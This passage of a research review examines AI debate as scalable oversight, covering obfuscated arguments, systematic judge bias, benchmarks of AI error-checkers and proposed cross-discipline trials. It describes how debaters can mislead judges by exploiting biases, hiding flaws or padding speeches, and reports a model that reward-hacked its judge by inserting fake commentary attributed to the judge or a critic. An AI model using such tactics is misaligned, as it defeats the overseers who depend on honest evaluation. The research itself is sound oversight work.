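Barnes praised the original work but did not think it solved the examples in her own report. A protocol can always avoid accepting an obfuscated argument by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. She had asked for a protocol that also accepts honest arguments that look like obfuscated ones, and this protocol still rejects those that depend on every step being right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that it errs on the side of safety, rejecting a true claim when an honest Alice has only an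 unstable argument for it.

Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the theory assumes they have the same abilities, as two copies of one model would. If Bob can also see Alice's reasoning or the material she worked from, she shouldn't be able to hide anything from him. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, Irving expects her to find arguments that Bob can't defend against. So the guarantee requires equal ability, but that is not enough if the debaters have different information.

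The only direct trial of the protocol so far included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so it is uninformative about whether an opponent can find them. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models to debate reading-comprehension questions. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover often produced subclaims unrelated to the claim it was defending. Guan and Hou attribute these results to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can teach. They may be right, but models this small also struggled with the basic task.

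### Judges who make the same mistake every time

All these protocols end with a human judgment. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists good human input, alongside a solution to obfuscated arguments, among the things debate needs in order to work. (UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute, where Irving did much of this work.)

Using several judges reduces the effect of random mistakes. If each judge is right 80% of the time and they err independently, a majority of eleven judges is right about 99% of the time. But adding judges doesn't help if they all have the same bias. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors of this kind. A debater who learns the bias can steer the debate towards it.

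Irving proposes a partial defense in UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. He assumes that people answer at most a small share of questions wrongly, say 1%, but that nobody knows which ones. One debater, Bob, may then choose up to 1% of all possible questions and replace the judge's answers to them with his own. If both debaters had unlimited computing power, his opponent, Alice, could win only with an argument that survives any such set of errors.

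The weak point is measuring the 1%. People may be wrong on 1% of the questions they normally meet, while trained debaters may produce strange questions that mostly fall within that 1%. Irving raises this problem himself. A commenter argued that Bob's allowance may also be far too generous. If there are a million possible questions, 1% is 10,000, enough to cover every question that bears on a 100-step argument. Bob could then defeat a true claim by overriding all the relevant answers. The same commenter asked how anyone could check the error rate on questions that have no ground truth. One reply was to compare the judges with larger, more expert teams given more time, but those teams may have the same bias.

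### Which arguments can be judged in pieces?

Mathematical proofs divide into steps more cleanly than any other arguments, but they are also the least stable, because one false step can ruin the whole proof. Debate would therefore save little work compared with checking every step. A proof assistant can check every step, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and keeping debate for the rest. When an argument is written in prose, dividing it cleanly can still hide a flaw like Kempe's, which lay in combining two valid steps, so whoever divides it must also include the claim that the steps work in combination.

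Security proofs and derivations in physics are also chains of steps. Physicists can make a result more stable by deriving it in several ways, as Petermann and Sommerfield did for the electron, so that a mistake in one derivation doesn't determine the answer. This works only if the derivations are independent. Hayakawa and Kinoshita's were not, because they all relied on one program.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect legal arguments to be stable, since courts weigh many uncertain pieces of evidence. That seems right for some factual disputes. But a prosecutor has to prove every element of a crime, and in the General Motors case a single incorrect number on a list cancelled the wrong registration. Dworkin's approach to hard cases is difficult to divide into parts, because it requires judges to consider the law as a whole.

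In medicine, a conclusion that rests on many trials can still hold if several of them are flawed. But the argument in the drug example above tolerates flaws in fewer than a quarter of the favorable studies, and Carlisle judged 26% of the trials whose patient data he could see to be fatally flawed. His sample was not representative, but it shows that an argument can be stable in the mathematical sense and still fail if errors are common enough.

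### Measuring how often the problem arises

Irving thinks that most experiments since 2020 have been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. A better experiment would use 400 questions with known answers, 100 each from mathematics, physics, law and medicine. Jacob Pfau, another researcher in the discussion with Barnes, suggested asking whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, and showing the proof only to the debaters. A legal version could ask whether a judgment relied on a particular precedent. Medical questions could use diagnoses that a biopsy later confirmed.

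For each question, one copy of an AI model would argue at length for a false answer. A second copy, told that the answer is false, would try to name a flawed step within a fixed budget. The first copy would then try the same task. Because the conclusion is false, every argument must contain a flaw or a false premise. An argument is obfuscated if neither copy can find either. If 10% of the arguments were obfuscated, the experiment would estimate the rate to within about three percentage points overall and six in each subject.

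To count false alarms, the organizers would also need 400 honest arguments of similar length, with opponents trying to discredit them. Judges would see both kinds without being told which were honest. Barnes wants such experiments to test whether judges reach the right answer very reliably, since judges could beat a baseline and still fail often. When an honest debater lost, having the debater try again with independent lines of evidence would test her suspicion that poor tactics explain some of the 2020 results. Repeating part of the experiment with a stronger model on the dishonest side would show how quickly the protection fades as the debaters become unequal.

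If the opponent located the flaw in all 400 false arguments, the true rate of missed flaws would probably be below 1%, but only for debaters like those tested. Barnes suspects that people are not naturally good at producing obfuscated arguments and that AI systems might be better. The organizers should therefore train the models to win debates, in a closed setting, before the test, and repeat the test with each new generation of models.

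## Do AI checkers find the errors experts miss?

AI systems already check papers for errors, much as an opponent in a debate would. They can go through a long paper in minutes, including the routine passages that referees tend to skip. But a list of suspected errors is useful only if enough of them are real.

### How many flags are real?

Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps, 10 of them wrong, and a checker flags 80% of the wrong steps and 5% of the correct ones. It flags 8 wrong steps and about 50 correct ones, so its *precision*, the share of flagged steps that are wrong, is about 14%. Precision is this low, even with a false-alarm rate of 5%, because the proof has 99 correct steps for every wrong one. For half the flagged steps to be wrong, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.8%.

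Checking the flagged steps a second time can help. If a second checker had the same rates and worked independently, it would keep an average of 6.4 of the 8 real flags and 2.5 of the 50 false ones. Precision would rise to 72%, while the overall detection rate would fall from 80% to 64%. But two copies of the same model are not independent, so the real gain in precision is probably smaller.

Low precision is tolerable when flags are quick to check. At five minutes each, a mathematician could check all 58 flags in under five hours, which is less than referees usually spend on a paper. Vague objections take much longer because the reader has to work out what they mean before deciding whether they are right.

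### Tests with known errors

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could find errors planted in research papers. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5 rewrote passages in papers accepted by a machine-learning conference so that a central claim no longer held. Discarding trivial edits left 713 pairs, each made up of a paper and an error. Five models, all from 2025, then ranked the passages they judged most likely to contain an error. GPT 5 did best, with the planted error among its first three passages in 19.2% of cases and among its first ten in 39.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the error among its first ten in 19.8% of cases.

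Natural errors are more realistic but harder to label. For the SPOT benchmark, Guijin Son and colleagues collected 91 errors in 83 papers, using withdrawn preprints and discussions on PubPeer. Xi and colleagues object that PubPeer commenters sometimes misread a paper, and that a withdrawn preprint may contain errors besides the one its authors named. A model could lose marks for finding one of those errors because it is missing from the answer key.

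*K2-Horizon* (Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, 2026) describes MathErrataBench, a benchmark drawn mainly from corrections that mathematicians made to their own preprints. A model receives the first version of a preprint and has to find the errors that the mathematicians later corrected. The benchmark contains 717 errors, not counting misprints, from 200 preprints, mostly in numerical analysis. In one preprint, for example, quantities that can never be negative follow a random process that starts at zero and is then negative half the time.

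| Model | Errors found | Serious errors found | Papers with every error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 77.4% | 95.7% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1% | 83.0% | 17.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53.8% | 80.9% | 24.5% |
| GLM-5.3 (open weights) | 51.5% | 89.4% | 17.0% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 21.6% | 53.2% | 6.0% |

GPT-6 Astra found 45 of the 47 serious errors, those that could be repaired only with an essentially new proof or a major loss. But it correctly described every error and its severity in only 12% of the papers. The 11 models had the most trouble with prose, finding on average only 35% of the places where the text claimed more than the mathematics showed, compared with 53% of the broken proof steps.

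These scores don't account for false alarms. Astra reported about 15 errors per paper, or about 3,000 in all, while the other models reported 2 to 7 per paper. If each of the 555 known errors it found matched one report, more than 80% of its reports were about something else. Those could be real errors that the authors never corrected or false alarms, and the benchmark doesn't distinguish between them. Astra's precision could therefore be anywhere from about 19% to nearly 100%. Its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is also hard to interpret, because Astra ran at its maximum reasoning setting and Sol at medium.

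### Law, medicine, science and code

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) lets us compare subjects and count false alarms. It contains solutions and arguments, many written by AI, in which specialists marked the errors. In some subjects, it also reports how well other specialists did at the same task. The table compares those other specialists with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the stronger models of early 2025.

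| Material | Specialists: flaws detected | Specialists: false alarms | Model: flaws detected | Model: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal arguments, by sentence | 82% | 4% | 86% | 8% |
| Surgical arguments, by sentence | 90% | 9% | 83% | 11% |
| Hard medical exam answers | 44% | 8% | 79% | 5% |
| Computer programs | 98% | 1% | 93% | 19% |
| Mathematics and engineering solutions | not measured | not measured | 95% | 32% |
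| Graduate-level science solutions | not measured | not measured | 92% | 42% |

In law, the model detected about as many flaws as the lawyer did, but raised false alarms at twice the rate. That result depends heavily on the model, since OpenAI's o3-mini detected only 49% of the same flaws. The legal arguments also came from only ten questions. The medical exam result makes AI look better than it should, because the single clinician in each case faced disputed questions. Recchia and colleagues had already removed 97 of the original 319 because neither of two other clinicians had chosen the official answer.

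The high false-alarm rates in mathematics and science would be a serious problem in practice. If 100 of 1,000 science solutions were flawed, the model would correctly reject about 92 of them and wrongly reject about 377 sound ones. A correct rejection also doesn't show that the model found the error, because a model can reject a solution simply for having a different answer from its own. The model rejected 92% of the flawed science solutions but identified the first wrong step in only 65%.

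Programmers and models both did badly at finding the flaw when an argument's conclusion about whether a program worked was right but the reasoning was wrong. Newton made this kind of error with the dice. A programmer identified the same flaw as a colleague in 26% of cases, and the best model, o3-mini, did so in 24%. On a broader set of arguments, most of which had wrong conclusions, both scored about 60%. The comparison is imprecise because the programmers often disagreed about whether there was a flaw.

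The table doesn't show which discipline's errors are easiest to find, because the researchers chose and prepared each set differently. It does suggest that AI checkers can find some errors in legal arguments, at least when lawyers agree on what is wrong with them.

### Audits of published papers

AI can check thousands of published papers for errors at low cost. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) ran a GPT-5-based checker on 2,500 papers from two leading AI conferences and a journal. One copy of the model listed errors, and a second tried to remove the false alarms. The checker reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of the papers. Many were small, such as a reference to the wrong equation. It marked mistakes as potentially substantive in 24% to 36% of papers, depending on the venue.

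One of the subtler mistakes was in a proof about neural networks that summarize a graph, meaning a set of points joined by arrows. According to the proof, two graphs with the same summary must have the same end points. But the summary combines the features of the end points without recording which point each feature came from, so two graphs with the same summary can have the same collection of features but different end points.

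To measure precision, the researchers checked 316 flags from 60 papers and judged 263 of them (83.2%) to be real errors. To measure detection, they planted 90 errors in copies of five papers they had co-written, and the checker found 60% of them. Applied to the average number of flags per paper, these rates suggest that the checker finds about 3.9 of the roughly 6.5 real mistakes in each paper.

Both corrections are rough. The 60 papers all had at least one flag marked as substantive, so precision may differ in the rest. The people who judged the flags had also built the checker, so they may have judged them leniently. The 60% comes from planted errors, so it may be too high and the 6.5 too low. Even so, 83% is far better than the one in seven in the example above, so GPT-5 was already useful for this kind of work in 2025.

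*From Euler to Today* (Rivin, 2025) is a much larger but much less reliable survey. An AI system attempted its own proofs of theorems in arXiv papers and compared them with the printed ones. It reported errors in 11.4% of 20,666 papers on dynamical systems, 9.6% of 23,761 on numerical analysis, 6.1% of 3,720 on category theory and 3.6% of 446 on geometric topology. Rivin suggests the differences may be due to how much calculation each field involves.

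The survey doesn't report how many of these errors were real. A system that wrongly flagged one correct paper in ten would produce rates like these even if none of the papers had errors. The figures are also inconsistent. Rivin gives the rate for category theory as both 6.1% and 0%, and the total number of papers as both 37,000 and 65,000. The paper counts in the table of error rates add up to about 49,000.

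The survey reports errors in seven papers by Leonhard Euler. For four of the seven, the system also marked its own proof as wrong. In one of those four, the survey gives a counterexample to Euler's claim about sums of powers of *x* and describes the gaps between the exponents as unbounded. That explanation is false, because the exponents are 0, 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 and so on, with no gap larger than 2. The counterexample may still refute Euler's claim. The differences between fields could just as easily reflect where the system makes mistakes as where mathematicians do.

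A much smaller test had no false alarms. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) used AI to check a few dozen published papers in areas he knows well. It flagged a mistake in five, and he confirmed all five. Some of the findings were counterexamples to published theorems. In another case, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol found a faulty step in the proof of Theorem 17 in a 2023 paper he co-wrote, but said that the theorem still seemed to hold. His co-author had noticed the same problem a few months earlier.

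With only five flags, the true precision could be as low as about half. Castillo-Ramirez says he doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed. If he checked 36 papers and a third contained an error, as in Bergman's reviews, the AI would have missed seven of the 12 faulty papers. Using it would still be worthwhile, since a flag with a specific counterexample took him only minutes to verify.

### Models that object to everything, or to very little

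Some models report errors in almost every article. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three open-weight models whether articles in eight journals contained clear errors of method, and told them to leave out anything uncertain. The share of articles flagged varied more by model than by journal. Google's Gemma 3 27B flagged 97% to 100% of the articles in every journal, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B flagged 58% in a humanities journal and 95% in one on sustainability.

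Gemma reported a clear error in nearly every article, so an editor who rejected all the articles it flagged would have almost nothing to publish. The high rate alone doesn't discredit it, because the checker that Bianchi and colleagues built also flagged nearly every paper, and most of its flags were real. Thelwall's informal check of 30 articles is stronger evidence. Some of Gemma's claims were wrong, others concerned trivial mistakes such as a missing decimal point, and only two pointed to a plausible problem of method.

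Other models miss most errors. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (August 2026), Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 conference submissions. A careful reader could find most of them by comparing passages. For example, one edit changed a speed-up of 2.25 times to 2.5 times in one place but left the correct number elsewhere. Two models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to cross-check the numbers and figures. They found fewer errors when they could see the figures than when they had only the text, and half of the text-only reviews described figures that the models had never received.

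These failures are weak evidence about the best current models, because Alharbi and Thelwall tested older or smaller systems that researchers can run on their own machines, and even the best open-weight models trail in MathErrataBench. The failures still matter to anyone using such systems now. A journal might well choose an open-weight model to keep unpublished manuscripts on its own computers, and Alharbi's results suggest that it should at least ask for specific checks instead of a general review.

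### Errors in the answer key

Tests of AI checkers also depend on experts getting the answers right. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that experts wrote and vetted. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (12 June 2026) announced a revision that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. According to systems-analysis.ru, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12. The revision changed problem statements and how answers are checked, so 42% is not the share of wrong answers.

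These errors survived in problems written to have a correct answer. The graduate-level science questions in the table above have the same weakness. Recchia and colleagues cite an estimate that between 74% and 100% of their official answers are right. They removed seven doubtful questions, but some of the model's apparent false alarms may still have been justified, as happened with GPT-6 Astra's supposed mistakes in TheoPhysEval.

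### Do people and AI systems miss the same errors?

AI checkers find some errors that experts miss. Castillo-Ramirez confirmed counterexamples to theorems that referees had passed, and formalization by AI exposed false claims that had stood for decades in the classification of finite simple groups. People also find errors that AI misses. Authors themselves had corrected most of the 717 errors in MathErrataBench. The 11 models together failed to find 72 of the 717, and 57 of those were minor.

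AI models tend to miss the same errors. If the 11 models had missed errors independently, at their actual rates, we would expect fewer than one error to be missed by all 11. Adding more models of similar ability therefore helps less than it would if their misses were independent. The six open-weight models together found 526 errors, fewer than GPT-6 Astra found alone.

It is less clear whether AI shares human readers' blind spots. Under Castillo-Ramirez's post, Michael Rozynski argued that models trained on a literature full of mistakes will miss more of them. Daniel Tan replied that later training, which uses automated checkers and human verifiers, corrects much of this. Neither offered data. The evidence favors AI on prestige bias. When Alharbi attached famous or obscure institutions to the same manuscripts, the models found errors at about the same rate, whereas mathematics referees openly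 give established authors more trust. However, the models missed four errors in five, so such a bias would be hard to detect.

MathErrataBench cannot settle the question, because people eventually found nearly all the errors in its answer key. It lacks the errors that people never notice, which are the ones an AI checker would be most valuable for finding.

Researchers could measure the overlap directly by planting 400 errors in a set of papers and having referees and an AI checker read the papers separately. Suppose the referees find 30% of the errors and the AI finds 60%. If they miss errors independently, both will miss 112. If the AI finds everything the referees find, both will miss 160, the same number the AI would miss alone. If they find no errors in common, both will miss only 40. An experiment of this size would estimate the share that both miss to within about five percentage points,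 which is enough to distinguish these cases.

Testing checkers on natural errors would require a longer study. Researchers could run a checker on 2,000 newly published papers, seal its reports for ten years, and then count how many of the errors discovered in the meantime appear in the reports. They could also formalize a random sample of the papers to look for errors that neither the checker nor any reader had found.

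Specialists would also have to check a sample of the flags at the start, without knowing which came from the AI, a referee or the organizers. The organizers would invent some flags about passages they had good reason to think sound, to test how readily specialists accept a plausible claim of error. The checker would be obsolete by the end of the ten years. Researchers could test a newer one on the same papers, but only if its training data left out the corrections.

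## Which disciplines would suit adversarial AI oversight?

The best discipline for testing adversarial oversight may not be the one that needs it most. Researchers can measure a judge's accuracy only if they already know the answers, but people who can easily get the answers can skip the debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained AI debaters on mathematics problems and withheld the known answers, because anyone who had such answers in practice would train on them directly.

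### What makes a discipline suitable

Some questions must have independent answers. Without them, researchers can measure only whether judges agree, and judges can agree on a mistake.

Arguments should also divide into steps that a judge can assess separately. How much this helps depends on how the steps combine. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proves that, under its protocol, one debate catches a wrong answer with probability 1/ρᵈ, where *d* is the number of times the debaters split a claim into smaller ones and ρ is roughly the number of separate parts of each split that could overturn the result alone. If ρ is 4 and *d* is 3, each debate has a 1 in 64 chance of catching the error, so it takes about 190 debates to have a 95% chance of catching it.

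In a suitable discipline, a debater who finds a flaw should be able to convince someone outside the specialty. Most people can follow the loaded-dice reply to Newton, but few could have identified the sign convention that Hayakawa and Kinoshita's program used.

Quick feedback also matters because it lets judges learn which arguments fool them, and lets the people training the debaters see when a system has started to win by misleading the judge.

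Judges should have different blind spots from the debaters and from one another. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested panels of seven AI judges that discussed a debate before deciding. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% when the panel mixed different models. When all seven judges were copies of one model, accuracy went from 51% to 48%, a drop that could be due to chance. The debaters must also really oppose each other. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) lists this as an assumption of simple debate, and two copies of one model might not satisfy it.

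The table rates the five disciplines on these criteria. The ratings are judgements based on individual cases, not measurements.

| | Independent answers | Separable steps | Flaws that convince outsiders | Quick feedback | Different blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Good. A formal proof or a counterexample settles a claim. | Good. Proofs are chains of steps, though one false step can ruin the result. | Partial. Outsiders can check a small counterexample but not a missing hypothesis. | Partial. Lean responds quickly, but readers may take decades. | Partial. Lean defers to nobody, but human judges may skip the steps that referees skip. |
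| Physics | Partial. Measurements test predicted numbers but not general theorems. | Good. Physicists can often derive a result again by another route. | Poor. Confirming a wrong sign usually means redoing the algebra. | Partial. Recalculation can be quick, but a precise experiment may take years. | Partial. Separate teams have relied on the same software or formula. |
| Cryptography | Partial. An attack proves a scheme insecure, but surviving attacks does not prove it secure. | Good. Security proofs have steps with stated conditions. | Good. Anyone can see that an attacker has recovered the secret message. | Partial. Some attacks run within an hour, but a scheme may wait years for an attacker. | Good. Attackers can start from the design and ignore the designer's proof. |
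| Law | Poor. Few questions have an answer outside the courts. | Partial. Claims have separate elements, but interpretation may depend on the law as a whole. | Partial. Anyone can confirm that a case does not exist, but spotting a misreading takes legal skill. | Poor. Death-row exonerations take about ten years on average. | Poor. Judges and advocates have similar training. |
| Medicine | Partial. Biopsies, autopsies and later illness give answers for some patients. | Good. Most conclusions draw on several findings or trials. | Partial. Outsiders can compare inconsistent numbers but cannot read a faint shadow on a scan. | Partial. Tests can settle a suspected heart attack in hours, but other outcomes take years. | Partial. Readers searching for the same disease miss the same surprises. |

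Mathematics and cryptography are the best disciplines for testing debate, but medicine probably has more to gain from using it. Doctors make a large number of consequential judgements, the usual checks miss many errors, and enough outcomes eventually become known to show whether debate is helping. Law may need help as much as medicine does, but it would be harder to tell whether debate was working.

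### Mathematics, cryptography and law

Once a proof assistant has accepted a complete formal proof, AI debaters have little reason to argue about its steps, but they can still argue about what it proves. In a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, an AI critic could look for a group that a definition wrongly admits. A mathematician could then check that one example without reading all the definitions.

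Proofs that nobody has formalized give debaters more to argue about, though perhaps not for long. If formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem takes 30 hours, many ordinary papers may soon take less work to formalize than to debate in front of expert judges. For now, researchers can hold a debate about a written proof, then formalize the proof to see which side was right. The formalizer would again have to record every repair.

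Cryptographers already have a contest much like debate, in which an attacker who breaks a scheme wins, whatever its designer says. Obscure schemes attract few attackers, but AI systems could supply more at low cost. The contest works less well when nobody can run the attack, as with Chen's lattice algorithm. Attackers also can't expose a faulty security proof if the scheme is secure anyway, as with OAEP. Debate about the proof would add most in these two situations.

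Law may suit debate less well than the practice of lawyers arguing before judges suggests, because finding flaws is not always the hard part. Sally Clark's jury heard what was wrong with the figure of 1 in 73 million and still convicted her, so a better critic might not have helped.

AI critics are more useful where no opponent is looking for errors, for instance when a defendant pleads guilty or when the lawyers on both sides want the same form filed. A non-lawyer can check the answers to some questions in these cases, such as whether a registration number belongs to the loan that a company is repaying. When competent lawyers disagree about what a statute means, a debate would show which reading persuades judges, but nobody could tell whether that reading was right.

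### Debates before human judges

Most experiments compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one AI system argues for an answer and the judge may question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that people are in much the same position when they decide whether to accept a single model's answer. In many experiments, though, the researchers make the AI argue for the wrong answer half the time.

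*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story but the judges could not, although software confirmed which quotations were genuine. In further tests with AI judges, making the debaters more persuasive raised the judges' accuracy, while making a single adviser more persuasive lowered it.

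*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest of these experiments to medicine. Sixty-eight people, half with mainstream views on Covid-19 and half with skeptical views, judged claims about it. Carro and colleagues tested claims about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The judges in both experiments answered before and after hearing the arguments.

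| | Subject | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Stories the judge could not read | 60% → 88% | 60% → 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Covid-19 claims | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Science and technology | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

(The 60% in the first row comes from people who answered with no help.)

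Debate did better than a single adviser in all three, but the first result is the least relevant to subtle errors because those judges lacked information that an opponent could supply by quoting the right passage. A referee who misses an error in a proof, by contrast, usually has the full text.

The other two results are weaker than they look. Among Rahman and colleagues' judges with mainstream views, debate beat the single adviser by about 15 percentage points, but among the skeptics the gap was under 5, which could be chance. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the percentages imply about 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the other. With groups that small, the 9-point gap between their final scores could also be chance. The rise within the debate group is better evidence, but that group started unusually low, and 58% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

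When a single adviser argued for a false answer, judges in Rahman and colleagues' study who had started with the right answer kept it only 49% of the time.

Judges also respond to style. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) had 369 people read debates about detective stories, the closest of these subjects to law. Rewriting one side's speeches to exploit a bias, for example by adding jargon or padding, moved verdicts 8.6 points towards that side, whether or not it accused the real culprit. The researchers used only rewrites that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary differences in style may matter less.

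None of these experiments recruited specialists as judges. A radiologist or a cryptographer would probably be harder to mislead, but might also be more attached to a first opinion.

### Debates before AI judges

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) covered more subjects by using AI judges. On nine sets of questions, including mathematics, science and logic, judges did better with debate than with an adviser who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. But when judges could see everything the debaters saw, they did little or no better with debate than alone.

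The researchers also let the adviser choose which answer to defend. On the text-only questions with nothing hidden, it chose correctly 84% of the time, so a judge who simply believed it would have scored 84%. Debate can improve on that only by helping judges reject the wrong answers in the other 16%. When an opponent attacked the adviser's answer, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers but also somewhat more of the right ones.

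*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) made this fairer comparison on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A stronger model proposed and defended an answer, with or without a critic, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In three of five pairings of models, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers. In the other two, the critic made no clear difference.

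In those two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also checked less with a critic present. One judge worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. In the successful pairings, almost all of the gain came from the critic's opening objection, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

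*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that debate did worse than independent advice. Small AI judges received arguments from two AI advisers on 620 difficult questions, selected from those on which the advisers disagreed. The judges averaged 49.2% after a debate, 57.0% after reading the advisers' separate arguments, and 62.1% when the advisers worked together to find the source of their disagreement and could change their minds.

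How debate compared with separate advice depended on the subject. They scored about the same on graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry (57% for debate and 56% for separate advice), but on a harder mixture of subjects, debate scored 38% and separate advice 55%.

The cooperative method has two weaknesses. A judge who always sided with the more accurate adviser in each pair would have scored 64.6%, better than any of the three methods. In one check, the judge accepted the advisers' answer in 605 of the 607 cases where they agreed. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are honest, so the method may suit experts who sincerely disagree but offers little protection against deceptive ones.

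Unlike the other experimenters, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model on the judge's verdicts. Without a critic, the model learned to win approval for wrong answers. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all its solutions contained fake commentary attributed to the judge or a critic. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when the researchers trained it on the true answers.

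This result depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length. The limit fixed that, but a subtle error can take more than 150 words to explain.

These experiments can't rank the disciplines because they used different judges, models and baselines, and those choices seem to matter at least as much as the subject. When Carro and colleagues gave the same kind of debate to several AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%.

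### Starting where answers are known

The usual plan is to develop debate first in subjects where answers can be checked, such as mathematics or programming. There, researchers can see when a model starts to fool the judge and discard protocols that reward it for doing so. Without known answers, they would see only the judge's growing approval. In the experiment just described, the judge's approval of the model trained without a critic kept rising while the model's accuracy fell.

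The objection is that success in programming may depend on judges being able to check claims, which is often harder in other fields. The critics that Elasky and colleagues tested helped only judges who checked the critics' claims. A judge can check a claim about a program by working through an example, but often has no equivalent way to check a claim about the best reading of a statute. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that in subjective fields a judge may find it much harder to tell a plausible argument from a sound one.

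Failure in one discipline may not predict failure in another, either. A protocol that fails on long proofs might still work in medicine, where a conclusion rarely depends on every step being right.

Making checkable subjects harder to check is a partial answer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. Debate still helped, and letting the model reply to the critic nearly made up for the weaker judge. But the questions still had definite answers. Researchers would do better to include law and medicine from the beginning, using the minority of questions in those fields that have definite answers, than to perfect a method in mathematics and hope it transfers.

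### A trial across five disciplines

A trial could compare the disciplines using the same protocol and similar errors in each. For each discipline, the organizers would collect 666 sound arguments of about 2,000 words. A copy of an AI model would plant one error in each argument in half the set, choosing the place where a specialist seemed least likely to notice it. Half the errors would consist of applying a result where one of its conditions fails, and the rest of drawing a conclusion stronger than the argument supports. Both kinds occur in all five disciplines.

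The errors would also have to be about equally hard to find in each discipline. The organizers could run a pilot in which specialists read without help, then adjust each set of errors until the specialists found about 30% of them. Otherwise a discipline could appear to suit debate only because its planted errors were easier to find.

A second copy of the model would defend every argument, sound or flawed. In the debate condition, a third copy would criticize the argument without knowing whether it contained an error. The speeches would have the same total word limit in both conditions, and the speaking order would vary. The judges would be specialists in the discipline but not in the exact topic, and they would have to locate the error, not just reject the argument. Researchers could use the sound arguments to measure how many false alarms the critic causes.

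The number of arguments follows from the difference the trial needs to detect. Suppose debate raises the detection rate by 25 points in one discipline and 5 in another. The organizers want an 80% chance of detecting this 20-point difference. Each discipline needs *n* flawed arguments, which different judges read with and without the critic. If detection rates are near 50%, where they are most variable, then

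*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / 0.20².

For an 80% chance of detection, *z*₂ is 0.84. For a single comparison at the usual 5% significance level, *z*₁ is 1.96 and *n* is 196. But five disciplines make ten pairs, so each comparison needs a stricter level of 0.5%. That raises *z*₁ to 2.81 and *n* to 333.

With an equal number of sound arguments and two readings of each argument, the trial needs 6,660 readings. If each reading took an hour and each judge did 20, each discipline would need about 67 judges. The trial would be far larger than the experiments above. Carro and colleagues calculated that 200 people in ten groups would be enough to detect what statisticians call a medium effect, but a group of 20 can measure a detection rate only to within about 22 percentage points.

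Law would be the hardest discipline to include. Before the oversight trial, three lawyers would have to agree that each planted error was an error. The organizers would have to replace any the lawyers found debatable, and should publish how many they replaced. If lawyers rejected half the planted errors and mathematicians rejected almost none, a high score for law would apply only to the questions on which lawyers already agree.
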